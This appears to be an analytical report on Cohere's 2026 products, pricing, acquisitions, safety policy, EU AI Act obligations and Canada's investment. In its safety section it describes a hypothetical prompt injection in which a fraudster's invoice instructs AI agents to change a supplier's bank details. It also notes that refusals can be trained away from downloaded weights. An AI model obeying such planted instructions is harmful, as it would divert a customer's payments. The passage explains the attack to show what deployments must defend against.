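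In August 2026, Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* listed Command A+ at $57.50 an hour for each instance, or running copy. An instance that ran continuously would cost about $504,000 a year. Customers could pause a model to save money, and running an instance for 50 hours a week would cost about $150,000 a year.

If a company instead rented two H100s all year at $3 an hour each, it would pay about $53,000. If running them took a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the total would be $103,000. If the company had to hire that engineer for the job, it would be $253,000. Both the rent and the salary are assumptions, and two H100s may handle fewer users than one of Cohere's instances. Even so, the example shows that now the model is free, Model Vault customers pay Cohere mostly for GPUs and for not needing their own staff to run them.

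North Mini Code, which has about a seventh as many weights, cost the same $57.50, so the price probably reflected a standard server rather than the model's value. Cohere has since switched to charging by the hour for each GPU, which explicitly ties the price to hardware. The August list also included North Large, a model missing from the public release notes. Cohere may be keeping a stronger model for paying customers, as Mistral has done.

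Encrypted vaults hide prompts from Cohere as well. The customer's software encrypts a request, and only a protected area of the processors can decrypt it. Cohere explains that each answer comes with a certificate the customer can check to confirm which code handled the request. Cohere lists models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral for encrypted vaults, but it lists the strongest open models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, only for standard ones.

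Cohere says that Vaults in the European Union serve only watermarked versions of the text models they support. A watermark is a slight pattern in the model's choice of words that software can detect. Cohere presumably does this to comply with EU rules on labelling AI-generated text. A European customer that runs the downloaded weights itself gets no watermark unless it adds one.

### North 2

Cohere released North 2 on 5 October 2026. The first version was mainly for asking questions and building agents for particular jobs. Most of the additions in North 2 are for recurring work that often runs unattended.

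The largest change is a new harness, the software that tracks an agent's steps, runs its tools and returns the results to the model between calls. The harness can carry out a long task alone but brings in a person for steps that need approval, according to Riley (2026) in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration*.

Suppose the purchasing department wants to know every Monday which supplier contracts are about to renew. An employee describes the job in ordinary language, and North generates a plan that she can edit. She tests the automation in a sandbox, where mistakes don't affect live systems, and then publishes it with a weekly schedule. Cohere's *Orchestrate agentic workflows with full control* describes these stages, along with a version history and a choice of model for each step. She could also build the process by dragging its steps into order.

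The automation has to calculate what leaving each contract would cost. The department can package that calculation as a skill that any agent in the company can use. The legal department then doesn't have to write its own, and corrections only have to be made once, but a mistake in the skill affects everyone who relies on it. The purchasing policy itself would go in a library, a shared collection of documents that agents can consult.

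North 2's agents also keep some memory between sessions. If the employee told her agent in October that the company was renegotiating the Norvik contract, the agent might still have that information in November. Paul Teyssier of Cohere told Kerner that context now lasts longer but gave no figure. Command A+ scored only 54% on Cohere's own memory test, so it would be safer for her to put anything important in the automation's instructions.

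Administrators can limit how many requests and tokens each user or group may use, set a cap for the whole organisation and send warnings before a limit applies. If the weekly check reads 200 contracts of 20,000 tokens each, one run uses 4 million tokens. If someone scheduled it hourly by mistake, it would use 672 million in a week. A department limit of 5 million tokens a day would stop the check a quarter of the way through its second run. It would also stop the employee's colleagues from using North until the next day, so the warning may be more useful than the limit.

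A customer with its own GPUs doesn't pay by the token, but it still has reason to limit usage. On two H100s, Command A+ can probably handle only about ten short requests at once, and a few busy agents could keep everyone else waiting.

Kerner points out that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer spending limits, but only for their own platforms. North can apply one set of limits to models from several suppliers. Administrators choose which models each team may use, so the purchasing department could keep Command A+ for finding clauses and use a stronger model to compare the 200 contracts. If that model runs on another company's servers, the contracts again leave the customer's premises.

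This flexibility lets customers replace the model easily, but it also makes North harder to leave. Cohere's May promise of "no vendor lock-in" with Command A+ is fair, because a customer can load other weights on the same GPUs. But a company that spends a year building automations, skills and libraries in North would have to rebuild much of that work to switch platforms. Selling North is probably a better business than charging for weights that soon become outdated.

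According to Riley, Cohere says a year of large deployments shaped North 2. The main outside endorsement came from HiddenLayer, which is also a partner that promotes its security products together with Cohere's. Cohere told Kerner that the price of North depends on each customer's infrastructure, usage, support and customisation needs, so other buyers may not get the C$600 price that Ottawa seems to pay.

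### The smaller releases

Cohere's other releases in 2026 show which parts of its technology it gives away and which it tries to sell. The terms below come from its release notes and apply to businesses.

| Release | What it does | Total weights | Terms for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | Text, images, reasoning and agents | 218 billion | Free download (Apache 2.0) |
| North Mini Code | Programming agents | 30 billion | Free download (Apache 2.0) |
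| Transcribe Arabic | Arabic speech to text | 2 billion | Free download (Apache 2.0) |
| North Small Translate | Translation in over 50 languages | 218 billion | Free download for non-commercial use only |
| Parse | Turns complex documents into structured text | 2.3 billion | Through Cohere or a cloud provider |
| Embed 5 | Finds related passages | not public | Through Cohere or a cloud provider |
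| Rerank 5 | Sorts passages by relevance | not public | Through Cohere or a cloud provider |

Cohere announced North Mini Code, the first model in a new generation, on 9 June. It uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. At 16 bits it needs about 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100, and at 4 bits it would fit on a good gaming graphics card. A defence contractor could therefore give its programmers an assistant without sending any code outside the company. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a free model of about the same size, scored higher on all four agent tests in a comparison that Raschka published in June. North Mini Code scored higher on SciCode, a test of scientific programming (38.2 to 35.8), and lower on the short problems of LiveCodeBench (70.3 to 80.4). Raschka warns that the scores came from several testers.

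North Small Translate has the same number of weights as Command A+, both in total and active per token, so Cohere almost certainly built one from the other. Cohere allows only non-commercial use of the translation weights, so a law firm may translate documents with Command A+ but not with the model Cohere trained for translation. A customer that wants both has to install two models and needs four H100s, a problem that Command A+ was supposed to solve.

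Cohere's search models are probably better protected from free competition than its language models. Embed produces lists of numbers that can't be compared with those from other companies' models, so a bank that switched suppliers would have to reprocess its whole archive. Rerank is easier to replace because it reads the original text each time.

Rerank 5 also has a new option called Context Focus, which finds the relevant passages in a document and gives their exact positions. If a search returns ten documents of 1,000 tokens each and the relevant passages average 150 tokens per document, the language model has to read 1,500 tokens instead of 10,000. Software could also use the positions for citations, linking the Norvik exit fee to its clause so the employee doesn't have to search the whole contract.

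### AISLE and cubic

Cohere bought two companies in November 2026 whose products find mistakes in software. It proposed to buy AISLE, a security company based in Prague, on 15 October and completed the purchase on 13 November. That day it also announced that it had bought cubic, a code-review company in London. Scott (2026) reports in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* that the prices are not public.

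AISLE's system searches large programs for unreported flaws, checks that they are real and helps repair them. Cohere says that in AISLE's first year of public operation, the system found more than 500 flaws that received entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These included all 12 flaws addressed in the January security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Cohere is AISLE's buyer, but each program's maintainers review such reports independently, so these figures are stronger evidence than most of what Cohere publishes about North.

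Customers that host North themselves still rely on Cohere for security fixes, and AISLE's 50 employees could help Cohere find flaws sooner. This has both benefits and risks for air-gapped customers, which are slow to install fixes, because an unpatched flaw can be more dangerous once Cohere has announced it than when nobody knows about it.

AISLE's founders have senior jobs at Cohere. Ondrej Vlcek leads a new security business, Cohere Cyber, and Jaya Baloo is responsible for the company's own security. Cohere announced that Stanislav Fort is joining the teams that train its models. Finding software flaws is a good training task for models because a program can often check whether the answer is right.

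The cubic deal is smaller in scope. The cubic team will form a group for secure coding, and its tools will help Cohere's engineers review their own work. Combined with North Mini Code, the tools could also become a product that reviews a bank's code on the bank's servers, but Cohere has not announced one.

Cohere says it has completed four deals this year, including Aleph Alpha and the purchase of Reliant AI, which works on healthcare and drug development. But Scott reported the same day that the Aleph Alpha merger was still in its final stages.

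### Selling through other companies

Cohere has just over 800 employees, and every private deployment needs people to install the software, connect it to old systems and train staff. Larger companies can supply many of those people. They also know the customers, which may matter more to a cautious insurer than the technology does.

Some partners add Cohere's products to what they already sell. Dell includes North in AI Factory, its package of servers and software, according to Constellation Research. Fujitsu sells Takane, a Japanese model that it developed with Cohere from Command R+. The telecommunications company Bell agreed to sell Cohere's tools to Canadian governments and businesses, The Logic reported. SAP, whose accounting and purchasing software many large companies use, announced in 2025 that it would offer North through its cloud in Europe.

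Cohere's two newest partners mainly sell labour. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, formed an alliance with Cohere on 5 October 2026. Cohere provides the models and North, and PwC advises clients on using them, starting in Canada. Stan found no client, contract value or timetable in the announcement.

HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, followed on 17 November with plans to adapt Cohere's products for insurance, finance and manufacturing in Canada and Germany. One of its examples is checking insurance claims against rules that differ between jurisdictions. The plan is more specific than PwC's, but EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* reports no customers or delivery dates either.

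Few named customers seem to have come to Cohere through these companies. The best-documented buyers of North, such as the Canadian government, dealt with Cohere directly. Cohere's product page displays the logos of Dell, Fujitsu, Bell and SAP beside those of banks that might use the software, which makes it hard to tell customers from resellers. PwC and HCLTech have had only weeks to find clients, so their lack of named customers means little yet, but Dell and Bell have had more than a year.

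The open licence also weakens Cohere's hold over its partners. HCLTech could install Command A+ for an insurer, charge for the work and owe Cohere nothing. It could just as easily install Qwen. Cohere gets paid only if the partner also sells North, Model Vault or one of the search models, so those products need to save the partner enough work to justify their price to the client.

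## Who answers for safety when the customer runs the model

Cohere can't see what most of its customers do with its models. That is a selling point, because a bank's questions stay inside the bank. But the bank also has to catch any employee who uses the model to write malware, because Cohere won't notice.

The Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, a safety policy announced in February 2025 (Cohere, 2025), divides the work of monitoring between Cohere and its customers. Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it watches for attempts to get harmful output and cuts off accounts that abuse the system. Customers that run the models privately or through another company's cloud are responsible for their own monitoring. The free release of Command A+ added users who have no contract with Cohere.

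| | Hosted by Cohere | Licensed private deployment | Free download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can spot misuse? | Cohere and the customer | The customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Can Cohere end access? | Yes, at once | Not on a disconnected system, though it can refuse to renew the licence | No |
| Who installs a corrected model? | Cohere | The customer, when it chooses | The user, after hearing about it |
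| Do Cohere's rules on use apply? | Yes | Yes, through the contract | No |
| Who handles an incident? | Cohere and the customer | The customer, with whatever help its contract includes | The user |

Model Vault's encrypted version is an exception to the first column. Cohere can switch that version off but can't read the prompts, so it would have trouble spotting misuse.

Suppose a fraudster sends the purchasing department an invoice with hidden instructions for any AI agent reading it to change Norvik's bank details. This is called prompt injection, and an agent that follows the instructions could send the next payment to the fraudster. If the same invoice goes to 200 companies using one hosted service, the host may see the nearly identical instructions arrive in a day and block them for everyone. If each company runs a private installation, it sees only one odd invoice. Cohere learns about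 the attack only if a customer reports it, and then 200 IT departments have to install the fix.

Private deployment also limits the damage from a break-in to one company's data, whereas a thief who gets into a host serving 200 companies might reach all of theirs.

To get this benefit, the customer has to decide who may use each agent, keep logs and have somebody read them, and be able to stop an agent at night. North has permissions, logs and approval steps. Command A+ on its own has none of these, so an organisation that downloads only the model has to build or buy them.

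### Cohere's rule for releasing a model

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Cohere's framework among twelve developers' policies. Some developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and treat a model that reaches one as an unacceptable risk. Cohere sets no such thresholds, arguing that research on these dangers is immature and that studies of biological risk look mainly at access to information without systematically comparing language models with the internet. The company concentrates on risks it can measure or observe today, such as insecure code and unfair summaries of job applications.

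Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from its earlier models. Its chief scientist makes the final decision. Before major releases, outside specialists try to break into the containers that hold the models.

This rule works for faults that stay equally harmful from one model to the next, such as profanity, but it works badly for abilities that improve. If an old model refused 90% of requests for malware but wrote malware that rarely worked, a new one could refuse the same 90%, write malware that does work, and still pass.

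The framework also fits free downloads poorly. Cohere rates malware and child abuse material as unlikely harms in business use because employers normally control what staff do on company systems. An anonymous person who downloads Command A+ has no employer overseeing how they use it. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot, and it has less control over a free download than it would over a chatbot.

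### From Command A's tests to Command A+'s

Cohere published fairly detailed safety results for Command A in 2025. It had trained the model to avoid harmful content in five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. The overall score was 70.4% safe answers, but results varied widely by area. Command A scored 89.7% on violence and hate, 87.5% on child sexual exploitation and 67.9% on misinformation. Since the overall score is a plain average of the five, the model must have averaged only about 53% on self-harm and sexual content.

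Cohere also tested whether changing the race or gender of job applicants in résumés meaningfully changed Command A's summaries. It did in about 1% of the tests for race and in none of the tests for gender. Cohere cautions that the search step, which picks the résumés, contributes more to unfairness in a hiring system than the summaries do.

The five areas don't include help with cyberattacks or weapons. Whoever runs the model can also change its safety mode, so an employer can impose strict mode on its staff without being bound by it. Someone with the weights can go further and train the model to stop refusing requests, which takes far less computing than the original training.

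Neither the Command A+ model card, *command-a-plus-05-2026-bf16* (Cohere, 2026), nor Cohere's documentation page for the model contains safety test results. The documentation lists safety modes as a feature but doesn't show how well they work. Cohere had written in its framework that it tests new versions on standard benchmarks, such as the bias benchmark BOLD, and publishes the results. It did so for two earlier models in its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024), using nearly 24,000 prompts.

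Cohere presumably tested Command A+ too, because its release rule depends on such tests. But a customer who reads the two pages can't tell how often the model helps with a harmful request or follows instructions hidden in an invoice. Leaving out the second figure is more serious because Cohere promotes the model for agents.

Government institutes could fill some of this gap. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, and Cohere states in its framework that it cooperates with such institutes internationally. For example, it says it submits its public models for benchmarks and for exercises in which testers try to make them misbehave. The framework doesn't name the Canadian institute or describe any work with it. It also predates Command A+ by 15 months, so it isn't evidence that any institute examined that model.

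### Gomez's case against a "cartel"

Gomez made his fullest argument about regulation in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on 13 September 2026. He accuses a few dominant Silicon Valley companies of using fear to win exemptions from competition law so they can write the safety rules for everyone and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel, but he agrees that AI needs guardrails and wants the rules to be based on scientific evidence.

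Gomez's main example is bond ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating firms for use in its capital rules without publishing how others could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites carmakers, who won a European exemption from competition rules in 1985 after arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars.

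The examples are a good argument for published criteria that smaller companies can meet, but a weaker argument that admitting more companies would make AI safe. A rating firm paid by the issuer has a reason to be generous however many competitors it has, and the same would be true of AI auditors. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since rules designed around the largest developers' safety departments would be expensive for a company of Cohere's size.

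Two days after the essay, The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported the CEO's view that a small group of Silicon Valley companies shouldn't be in charge of ensuring AI is safe. That is reasonable, but Cohere's chief scientist decides whether Cohere's own models are safe to release. Outside testers and customers contribute, but under Cohere's framework none of them can veto a release.

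*AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Gomez also challenged doomsday predictions at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference, which fits the framework's scepticism about catastrophic risks. But Gomez says in his essay that he doesn't downplay the dangers, and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. Testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, so this danger meets Cohere's own standard for what to test. Cohere should have the expertise to run these tests. In November 2026 it appointed its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo, a co-founder of AISLE, whose system finds such flaws.

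### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in support of open-weight models. It started with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and had more than 50 by 25 July, when Cohere announced it had signed. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had also signed, and that Anthropic was the only major company that had not. So not all of the companies that Gomez would soon accuse of wanting to control AI opposed open weights.

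The letter argues that open models would make the American AI economy more competitive. It also warns against copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address distillation, and they oppose restrictions on open models. Frosst's reason for supporting open models was closer to Cohere's sales pitch. He wrote that the people who use the technology need to control it, and he promised that Cohere would keep releasing open models.

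The best argument for his position is probably the US government's decision a month earlier to temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. A ministry running Command A+ on its own servers would have kept its access during such a ban. Open weights also let researchers test a model without asking its developer, so anyone with the hardware could run the safety tests missing from Cohere's pages for Command A+.

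Cohere could arguably provide both benefits without giving the model to everybody, but both would then depend on Cohere. A ministry with a licensed private copy would also have kept working, but it would need Cohere's permission again when the licence ended, which is the kind of dependence it was trying to avoid. Cohere could also lend the weights to researchers under an agreement, but it would then choose who examined its model.

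The case against open weights is that a release is permanent. If researchers discover next year that a model is good at something dangerous, a company that hosts the model can block dangerous requests or withdraw it that day. Cohere can't recall downloaded copies of Command A+ or tell who has them, and some of those people may have already trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Defenders can answer that Command A+ gives criminals very little they didn't already have. The best open-weight models did much better than Command A+ on Terminal-Bench Hard, so a criminal who wants help breaking into computers would choose one of those.

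That argument is a convincing defence of releasing Command A+, but a much less convincing one for releasing every future model, because it works only for developers who are behind the leading open models. If Cohere catches up, it will need to show that a new model is safe enough to release permanently, and it can't show that with a rule that compares each model with its previous one.

### What the EU AI Act requires of Cohere

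The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. Cohere is a provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Under European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of such a model has four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
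3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

The first two don't apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, but the other two still do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the exemption covers only models released without monetisation.

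Command A+ is free to download, but Cohere also charges to host it in Model Vault. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists paid hosting and paid support among the signs of monetisation, so Cohere can't safely assume that the open-source exemption applies. Cohere could argue that anyone can use the full model without paying for hosting or support.

The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token, so Command A+, with 25 billion active weights, would have reached the threshold after about 67 trillion tokens. Cohere has not published the total in its model card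 or documentation, but the model is probably below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model matches the most advanced ones, which Command A+ does not.

According to the European Commission, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but its safety and security chapter is meant for models with systemic risk. Cohere's signature is therefore weak evidence that it tested Command A+ for serious dangers. In July, Cohere also signed a second code, on marking AI-generated content (Cohere, 2026), which helps explain the watermarks in its European vaults.

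Cohere has published the required training summary, in which it names its German subsidiary as the provider. Version 1 of Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) is dated 31 July, ten weeks after the model's release and two days before the Commission could start fining providers. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, Cohere gives broad categories such as educational and government content. A publisher could not use this to find out whether Cohere had trained on its articles.

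### When the customer becomes the provider

A customer that fine-tunes Command A+ takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If, for example, Cohere trained the model on 20 trillion tokens and a ministry trained it further on 100 million tokens of its own documents, the ministry would have used about 0.0005% as much computing as Cohere. Even a customer that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

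The customer's use of the model is much more likely to create legal duties. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including the selection of job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. A bank that bought North to search documents and then set up an agent to rank job applicants would become a provider, even if it never changed the model's weights.

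Cohere would stop being the legal provider of that system but would have to help the bank comply, including by supplying technical documentation, details of known failures and access for testing. Cohere can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn North into a high-risk system, so the bank should check its contract before it builds the agent.

If the bank built the agent from a free copy of Command A+, its position would be less clear. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act requires the bank to have an agreement with Cohere, even if it downloaded the model without contacting the company. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how suppliers and customers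 should divide these responsibilities, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

Organisations that only use a high-risk system have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires competent human oversight, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, and reports of risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell affected workers that the system is in use. In an air-gapped installation, only the customer could do most of this.

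The rules for hiring and similar uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, a bank's hiring agent still has to comply with discrimination and data protection law, and the bank can't pass that responsibility to Cohere by pointing out that Cohere trained the model.

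## October to December 2026: Canada's stake and Cohere's finances

On 29 October 2026, the Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, as part of a funding round that could raise C$7 billion. The full round would be about three times what Cohere had raised by the end of September 2025. A bank that builds a hiring agent on North will need Cohere's help with documentation, and a ministry that hosts North will need security fixes for as long as it uses the platform, so both depend on Cohere staying in business.

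### Revenue since 2025

Cohere is a private company, so outsiders know its revenue only from occasional company statements, press leaks and estimates. Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation* puts it at US$13 million a year in late 2023. BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* reports that the company had passed US$100 million in annualised revenue (revenue over a short recent period, scaled up to a year) by August 2025. Cohere expected US$200 million by the end of 2025. Both figures were reportedly far below its earlier sales forecasts.

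Sacra estimates that Cohere beat the year-end target and finished 2025 with US$240 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the contracts in force. In October 2026, Cohere reported that its ARR had grown more than 165% in the year to the end of September. It doesn't seem to have published its total ARR or its profits or losses.

We can estimate ARR in September 2026 from its level a year earlier. Growth at a steady rate from US$100 million in late May 2025 would have brought annualised revenue to about US$150 million by the end of September if it was on course for Cohere's target, or about US$165 million if it was on course for Sacra's higher figure. Growth of 165% multiplies these by 2.65, which gives roughly US$400 million to US$440 million a year later. This estimate relies on other estimates and treats annualised revenue and ARR as the same thing.

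| Date | Yearly rate of revenue (US$) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 13 million | Datamation |
| March 2024 | 35 million | BetaKit |
| End of 2024 | 62 million | Sacra's estimate |
| May 2025 | just over 100 million | BetaKit |
| End of 2025 | 240 million | Sacra's estimate |
| September 2026 | about 400–440 million | Estimated from Cohere's growth rate |

According to Sacra, Cohere added about US$200 million of ARR in the first nine months of 2026, compared with US$178 million in all of 2025. Its percentage growth has slowed since 2025, when ARR nearly quadrupled, but that is normal for a company of this size.

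The customer count is harder to interpret. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) reported that it rose 20-fold in a year to 300, so it was only about 15 in 2025. That can't include everyone who paid to use a Cohere model. The company probably counts only some kinds of contract, perhaps those for North or above a certain size, but it doesn't seem to have published a definition.

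If the customer count is right and covers most of the revenue, ARR per customer fell by 87%, from at least US$10 million to about US$1.4 million, because ARR grew 2.65-fold while the number of customers grew 20-fold. Having more customers could make Cohere less vulnerable, since a company with only 15 is in trouble if two of them leave. But a few very large contracts could still account for much of the revenue, and Cohere has not said how much comes from its biggest customers.

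François Chadwick, Cohere's chief financial officer, credits the growth to the company's emphasis on security and efficiency. He said this attracts customers who face rising computing costs and AI-driven hacking (杨, 2026, *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元*).

### From US$20.5 billion to C$35.7 billion

In August 2025, investors put US$500 million into Cohere at a valuation of US$6.8 billion. A further US$100 million that September raised the valuation to about US$7 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cohere*. When Cohere (2026) announced its next round, Series E, its valuation was reported as US$20.5 billion in some places and C$35.7 billion in others. Only the second figure, which is in Canadian dollars, includes the new money.

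| | US dollars | Canadian dollars, at 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | 20.5 billion | 28.7 billion |
| New money, if the round reaches its target | 5.0 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Value after the new money | 25.5 billion | 35.7 billion |

The C$35.7 billion valuation therefore assumes that Cohere raises the full C$7 billion. If it raised only US$3 billion, the company would be worth US$23.5 billion (C$32.9 billion) at the same share price. Telecompaper's headline, *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, was premature because Cohere had announced only a first close, in which some investors sign and others can still join.

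Cohere declined to say how much investors had committed. Dina reported that Chadwick told Bloomberg the first close included "most of it", which would mean more than US$2.5 billion. Schwarz Group, which leads the round, has committed US$600 million, and Canada's share is worth up to US$1.14 billion. If Chadwick was counting all of Canada's money, the other investors must have promised at least US$760 million between them. They include Nvidia, Bell's venture arm and Prosperity7 Ventures, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco.

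The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026) calculates that Cohere's value rose to 3.6 times its level of a year earlier, but that figure includes the new funding. Without it, the value rose to 2.9 times its earlier level while ARR rose to 2.65 times, so revenue growth accounts for most of the increase.

Most of the increase had also happened by April, when the merger agreement with Aleph Alpha valued the combined company at about US$20 billion. It isn't clear whether October's US$20.5 billion also includes Aleph Alpha. If it does, and Aleph Alpha's shareholders get about 10%, the remaining share was worth about 2.6 times Cohere's September 2025 valuation, an increase almost exactly in line with ARR growth.

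Investors are paying about 50 times the estimated ARR. If ARR grew another 165% in the next year, the same US$20.5 billion would be 19 times ARR, but if growth stopped, the price would be very hard to justify.

### What Ottawa and Cohere promised

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the investment in Montreal on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. He said the government would invest on a "commercial basis", alongside private investors (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). At the target valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. The government will pay in stages, and how much of the stake it already holds does not seem to be public.

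In return, Cohere made five commitments, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) lists in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*. Several of the commitments leave important details unspecified.

| Cohere's commitment | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Create at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs in Canada | 2030 | Whether staff of companies that Cohere buys count |
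| Commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada | 2030 | Whether renting capacity counts |
| Keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters | None given | How much of its management and research must stay |
| Invest in research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates | None given | How much money and how many places |
| Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None given | What this work consists of |

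The jobs target is demanding. Cohere grew from 450 employees in August 2025 to just over 800 in November 2026, including staff in other countries and people who joined through acquisitions. At that pace it would add about 1,100 more by the end of 2030. To meet the target, Cohere would have to add nearly all its new staff in Canada or grow faster, while also building up its offices in Berlin and Heidelberg.

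The C$1.7 billion for computing is slightly more than the government's entire investment. Since Cohere has no data centres, it may meet the commitment by signing long leases with companies that do. Much of the money would then pay for American-designed chips made in Taiwan, although Canada would still gain domestic computing capacity. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reported that Cohere also plans to invest C$4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. It isn't clear whether this includes the C$1.7 billion.

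The promise to "keep working" with the AI Safety Institute implies that the two already work together, though Cohere's 2025 safety framework doesn't name the institute. The commitment would be more useful if it required the institute to test new models before release and publish the results.

The government promises regular reporting on Cohere's progress. But the public record does not seem to show whether the government has voting rights, a board seat or a veto over a sale, or whether there is a penalty for missing a target. Scott (2026) reports in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* that venture capitalists were still asking what milestones Cohere must meet and what control the government gets.

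Paying in stages gives Ottawa some power even without those rights, because it can withhold the next payment. That power ends with the last payment. If Ottawa made its last payment in 2029 and Cohere moved its researchers abroad in 2031, the government would need a contractual right in order to object. Withholding money could also backfire. If Cohere missed its jobs target because sales were poor, losing the next payment would make its problems worse and reduce the value of the shares the government already owned.

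A 4.5% stake is too small to block a sale by itself, since Canadian companies generally need two thirds of the votes to approve a merger. But the Investment Canada Act already lets Ottawa block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. The Act can't make a company hire in Toronto or build computing capacity in Quebec, so these commitments probably matter more than the stake's voting power.

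In December 2024, the federal government committed C$240 million to Cohere for computing capacity, under what Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* calls the Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. The new commitment is almost seven times as large, and Cohere can also spend it on staff, acquisitions or training. In return, the government gets shares, which it could eventually sell.

Ottawa has spent far less as a customer. Its disclosed contracts for Command A and North total about C$2.6 million, compared with the C$1.6 billion it may now invest. At North's apparent price of C$600 per user a year before tax, providing it to 100,000 public servants would cost C$60 million a year, so C$1.6 billion would cover more than 26 years. Such an order would add to Cohere's revenue and show whether people used the product, but it wouldn't provide the large sums Cohere needs upfront to train models.

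### The argument over the stake

The government had given signs that it might invest. A year earlier, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had promised to make Cohere "a Canadian champion", and in its AI strategy in the summer of 2026 the government confirmed that it would take stakes in promising AI companies.

AI minister Evan Solomon told Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, that equity stakes were part of a broader strategy to keep companies like Cohere in Canada. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne expects the state to play a larger role in creating domestic champions, according to Nichols (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*.

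Carney mainly argues that the investment will give Canadian businesses and governments more choice in AI and more control over sensitive information. They could already get much of that control by hosting the software themselves, but they also need someone to keep improving it. Aleph Alpha's customers could do nothing when the company stopped competing to build large models. A well-funded Cohere is less likely to stop, which is probably the best argument that the stake helps Canada's sovereignty.

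The government also says Canadians will share in Cohere's success. If Cohere's value doubled from C$35.7 billion and it issued no new shares, Canada's stake would be worth C$3.2 billion. Cohere will probably need to raise more money, though, and a later round that sold 20% of the company would reduce Canada's share from 4.5% to 3.6%. If Cohere failed, Canada could lose up to C$1.6 billion, or about C$39 per person.

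Some critics object to the government picking winners at all. The finance blog OPM Wire argues that there is no reason to think officials can identify Canada's next great technology company. It also says that Cohere is missing from the leaderboards that show which models people pay to use, and that favouring a supplier with weaker models does the public a disservice.

The leaderboard argument is weaker than it sounds, because usage rankings generally rely on traffic through online services and would not count a bank that runs Command A+ in its own data centre. The complaint about quality is fairer, since Command A+ trails many other open-weight models in independent tests.

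Defenders can reply that Ottawa didn't choose alone, since professional investors agreed to the same round. Two Canadian pension managers, PSP Investments and the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan, had already invested in Cohere in 2025. Pension managers have to earn a return and have little reason to care about national champions.

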